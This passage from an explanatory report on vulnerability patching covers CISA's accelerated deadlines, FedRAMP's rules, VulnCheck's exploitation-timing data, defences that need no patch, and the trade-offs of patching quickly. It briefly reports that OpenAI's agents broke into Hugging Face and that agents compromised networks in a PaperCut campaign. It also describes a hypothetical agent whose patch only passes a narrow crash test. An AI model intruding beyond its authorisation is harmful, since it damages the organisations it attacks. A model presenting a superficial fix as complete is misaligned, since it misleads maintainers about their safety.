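Agencies may also struggle to get the answers. According to the directive, CISA publishes its ratings of automation and impact for every CVE. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs, which leaves agencies to assess the rest themselves. (His company, VulnCheck, sells such ratings.) CISA's list of exploited flaws also included only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoys in early 2026. The missing flaws included two that attackers had used to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency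 miners. Both were in Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

The directive partly makes up for such gaps, because a flaw can get a three-day deadline before anyone is known to have exploited it. It also doesn't rely on forecasts like those from EPSS, so it should be less affected if attackers become harder to predict.

### Whether anyone will comply

The deadlines become mandatory for agencies on 7 December 2026. New rules take effect the same day at FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP had planned to require them from June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but brought the date forward to match the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). Cloud providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

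FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in requiring providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. But they are looser in letting providers go without a full fix for many flaws, as long as the provider makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically.

Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that such companies shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through what SC Media describes as unknown flaws. Patching published flaws faster wouldn't have kept those agents out, though detecting the intrusion sooner might have limited what they did.

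Nobody has compliance figures for the new deadlines yet, and the record of earlier directives isn't encouraging. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive behind the KEV list didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026) reports that 86% of 102 agencies missed a June 2025 deadline for securing their cloud accounts, and that 76% still hadn't complied eight months later. Those percentages can't be applied to patching, which is different work from changing cloud settings. But CISA had no power to enforce the cloud directive, and a short deadline won't speed up patching much by itself.

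Agencies have also been inconsistent in overseeing cloud providers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined eight cloud systems and found that agencies fully performed continuous monitoring for three. It also found that some agencies didn't always review the monitoring reports their providers sent, and FedRAMP's new rules will produce more of these reports. In a separate review, GAO recommended that CISA address data quality problems in the monitoring programme that agencies will use to report on the directive, so the first compliance figures may not be very reliable.

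In October, CISA gave federal agencies a short deadline to fix PHP flaws that attackers were already exploiting. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that agencies had two days left. The deadline fell eight days after PHP's developers released the fix and twelve days after one of Amazon's decoys recorded an exploitation attempt. So a deadline of a few days can still end more than a week after the patch is released, depending on the date from which the days are counted.

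### How far patching can reach

In VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026, attackers first exploited 23.4% of the flaws on or before the day the CVE entry was published, 15.2% within the next 31 days, and 61.4% later. As a rough upper limit, an organisation that installed every patch on publication day could have been ahead of the first known exploitation for 76.6% of the flaws.

An organisation that took 31 days would have been ahead for about 61%, and one that took a year for about 30%. By this measure, cutting the time from a year to a month gains twice as much as cutting it from a month to a day. Many organisations are still closer to the slow end, especially with servers and network equipment.

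The 76.6% is a maximum because some flaws have no patch on the day their CVE entry comes out, and because the dates show when somebody first noticed exploitation, which may be long after it began.

The number is based on a count of vulnerabilities, not victims, so it doesn't mean that perfect patching would prevent three quarters of break-ins. The MOVEit flaw, which had thousands of victims, would count once, as would a flaw in a website plugin with a dozen users.

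The number also leaves out the protection that patching gives to later targets of a former zero-day. On such a list, the PaperCut flaws would count as exploited too early for patching to help, even though the update would have protected the servers that agents attacked after the advisory.

The 76.6% is a share of flaws, so it can be multiplied by Verizon's 31%, the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, only if every flaw on VulnCheck's list led to the same number of breaches. Even then, the result of about 24% would overstate how many breaches perfect patching would prevent, because some attackers would switch to stolen passwords or pay more for zero-days.

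### Defences that need no patch

Suppose a hospital has a 6% chance each year of a break-in through a known vulnerability in its internet-facing servers, and a 4% chance of one through an unknown vulnerability. Perfect patching would remove the 6% and leave the 4%. If the hospital instead took 60% of those servers off the internet, and they were typical of the rest, both risks would fall by 60%, also leaving a total of 4%. Doing both would leave 1.6%.

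These numbers are invented, but they show why removing exposed services is attractive to someone who doesn't know which kind of flaw agents will use. Removing them also helps against intruders who need no flaw, like the one who got into FortiGate firewalls through open management pages. Under the directive, taking a machine off the internet can also lengthen its deadline. The usual method is to put servers behind a VPN gateway, but gateways have serious flaws of their own, so this helps only if somebody maintains the gateway.

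Separate networks and limited privileges reduce the damage an intruder can do. If the print server can't contact the machines that hold patient records, and doesn't run under an administrator's account as some did in the PaperCut campaign, the intruder has to find another way to reach those machines. But in Verizon's data, organisations were also slow to fix excessive permissions, so a company that can't keep up with its patches shouldn't assume it will do better with permissions.

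Web filtering, which Madhavapeddy proposed as "virtual patching", rejects requests that resemble an attack before they reach a website. One company can add a rule for thousands of customers within hours, so filtering is useful between a flaw's disclosure and the customer's next maintenance slot. It is weaker against zero-days because whoever writes the rule needs some idea of what the attack looks like. An agent can also rephrase a rejected request and try again, so filtering gives customers time to patch but doesn't replace the patch.

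Detection can work without any knowledge of the flaw, because intruders tend to do similar things once they get in. A print server has no reason to read stored passwords, so an alarm can go off whether the intruder used a zero-day or a five-year-old flaw. But the PaperCut agents took as little as five minutes to gain control of a whole network, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be much too late. Against agents, the alarm probably has to trigger an automatic response, such as cutting the server off from the network. Each false alarm may then interrupt somebody's work.

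Safer programming languages prevent some flaws. In C and C++, a program can read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, a mistake behind many of the browser and operating system flaws that agents have exploited in tests. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes. Google has reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing most new code in safer languages. But rewriting old programs takes years, and no language would have prevented the mistake in the gym-booking system. If memory errors become rare, agents will presumably spend more time on mistakes like that.

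### Finding flaws earlier and releasing fixes sooner

A flaw that developers find before release never becomes an n-day, because no customer has the faulty version. Money for finding flaws is therefore best spent on new code. Cloud services come next, since the provider can repair every copy itself, as BeyondTrust did. Software that customers run themselves comes last, because they have to install another patch for each flaw found.

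Open-source maintainers already can't keep up with vulnerability reports, so funding discovery without funding repair would mostly lengthen the queue. Many maintainers are volunteers, and paying a developer to check reports, write fixes and test them might do more good than finding another thousand vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck thinks AI companies have exaggerated the danger of flaws found by AI. It also expects wider access to strong models to help defenders more than attackers, at least for now, arguing that developers can find and fix flaws before attackers discover them. That may be right, but VulnCheck's records don't include flaws that attackers keep to themselves.

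Developers can also shorten the time during which a fix is visible but nobody can install it. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. If 1,000 copies of a program stay vulnerable for those 19 days, that makes 19,000 copy-days of exposure before any user can do anything about it. What follows depends on how quickly users install the update:

| How fast users patch half of the remaining copies | Exposure before release | Exposure after release | Share before release |
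|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 days, like a browser that updates itself | 19,000 | about 2,900 | 87% |
| Every 30 days, like a typical server | 19,000 | about 43,300 | 31% |

So for software that updates itself quickly, the developers' own delay could be most of the patch gap. A project could shorten this delay by preparing security fixes in private, or by adding them to the public code just before a release. Fewer outsiders would review each fix, and releasing more often would leave less time for testing. But shortening the delay protects every user, including those with no IT staff, and takes far less effort than persuading a million people to update faster.

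### What fast patching costs

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The update contained new detection rules rather than a vulnerability patch, but it shows how quickly automatic distribution can spread a mistake.

Whether to delay a patch depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Suppose one patch in 200 breaks something at a hospital, at a cost of $100,000, and that waiting two weeks lets other customers discover the problem first. Waiting then saves an average of $500 per patch. If a break-in would cost $5 million and the chance of one during those two weeks is 1 in 50,000, waiting has an expected cost of only $100, so the hospital should wait. For a flaw that agents are already exploiting, the chance might be 1 in 500.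 The expected cost of waiting would then be $10,000, so the hospital should patch at once and accept the occasional outage. This is the reason for setting different deadlines for different flaws. A large organisation can also patch a few machines first and the rest some hours later, which catches many faults without much delay.

Malicious updates, like those in the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks, are harder to guard against. A short delay on routine updates gives researchers time to notice a problem, but SolarWinds customers had been installing tampered software for months before anyone noticed. An attacker who controls a supplier could also label the harmful version an urgent security fix. Limiting what the software can reach on the network would help in both cases.

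Small organisations may have nobody who can patch in three days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the directive's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that everyone should follow, and notes that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. A dentist with one server would do better to turn on automatic updates, or to pay a hosting company to run the software, than to start rating vulnerabilities. However, a break-in at the hosting company can affect all its customers at once.

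AI can write patches quickly, but a quick patch may stop a crash without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose Quayside, the invented file-sharing server, crashes when someone uploads a file with an extremely long name. An agent adds a length check to the upload page, and uploads with long names no longer crash the server. But Quayside also accepts files by email, and the same faulty code still handles their names. The patch would pass a test that only repeats the original crash. Publishing it would do harm by showing attackers where to look while customers believed they were safe.

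People write incomplete patches too, as the many variants of old flaws in Google's review of 2022 suggest. Nobody has shown that AI-written patches are worse on average, but a maintainer with many reports to answer may accept a plausible patch without finding the root cause. As a precaution, maintainers can have another agent attack the patched version before release. This should be affordable, since Pu and colleagues paid about $4 per attempt to turn a Linux patch into a crash.

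### What each view would pay for first

The three views lead to different budgets:

| View | First call on the money | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities dominate | People and automation for patching; replacing devices that no longer get updates | Agents can turn a patch into an attack within hours |
| Discovery is the greater danger | Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, ideally before release | Customers can't patch a flaw the vendor doesn't know about |
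| The division misleads | Login security, limited privileges, separate networks and shorter embargoes | Intruders often need no vulnerability, and a hint may be enough to find one |

Supporters of all three views should want fewer services exposed to the internet, which helps against every route of attack except through trusted suppliers and deceived employees. They should also want quick patches for exposed machines that attackers can take over automatically, since even someone who worries mainly about zero-days needs customers to install the fixes. Shortening the wait between a fix becoming public and its release helps whether attackers read the fix or hear a rumour about it.

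Part of the remaining disagreement goes away once we consider who is paying. A hospital can't search Windows for flaws as cheaply as Microsoft can, so it should spend its money on securing its own servers, passwords and networks. A software company should spend more on finding and fixing flaws and writing safer code. Governments have a harder choice, because they run old systems that need patching and can also pay for security work on software that everyone uses. How they should split the money depends largely on what share of the flaws defenders find would otherwise have been found by attackers.
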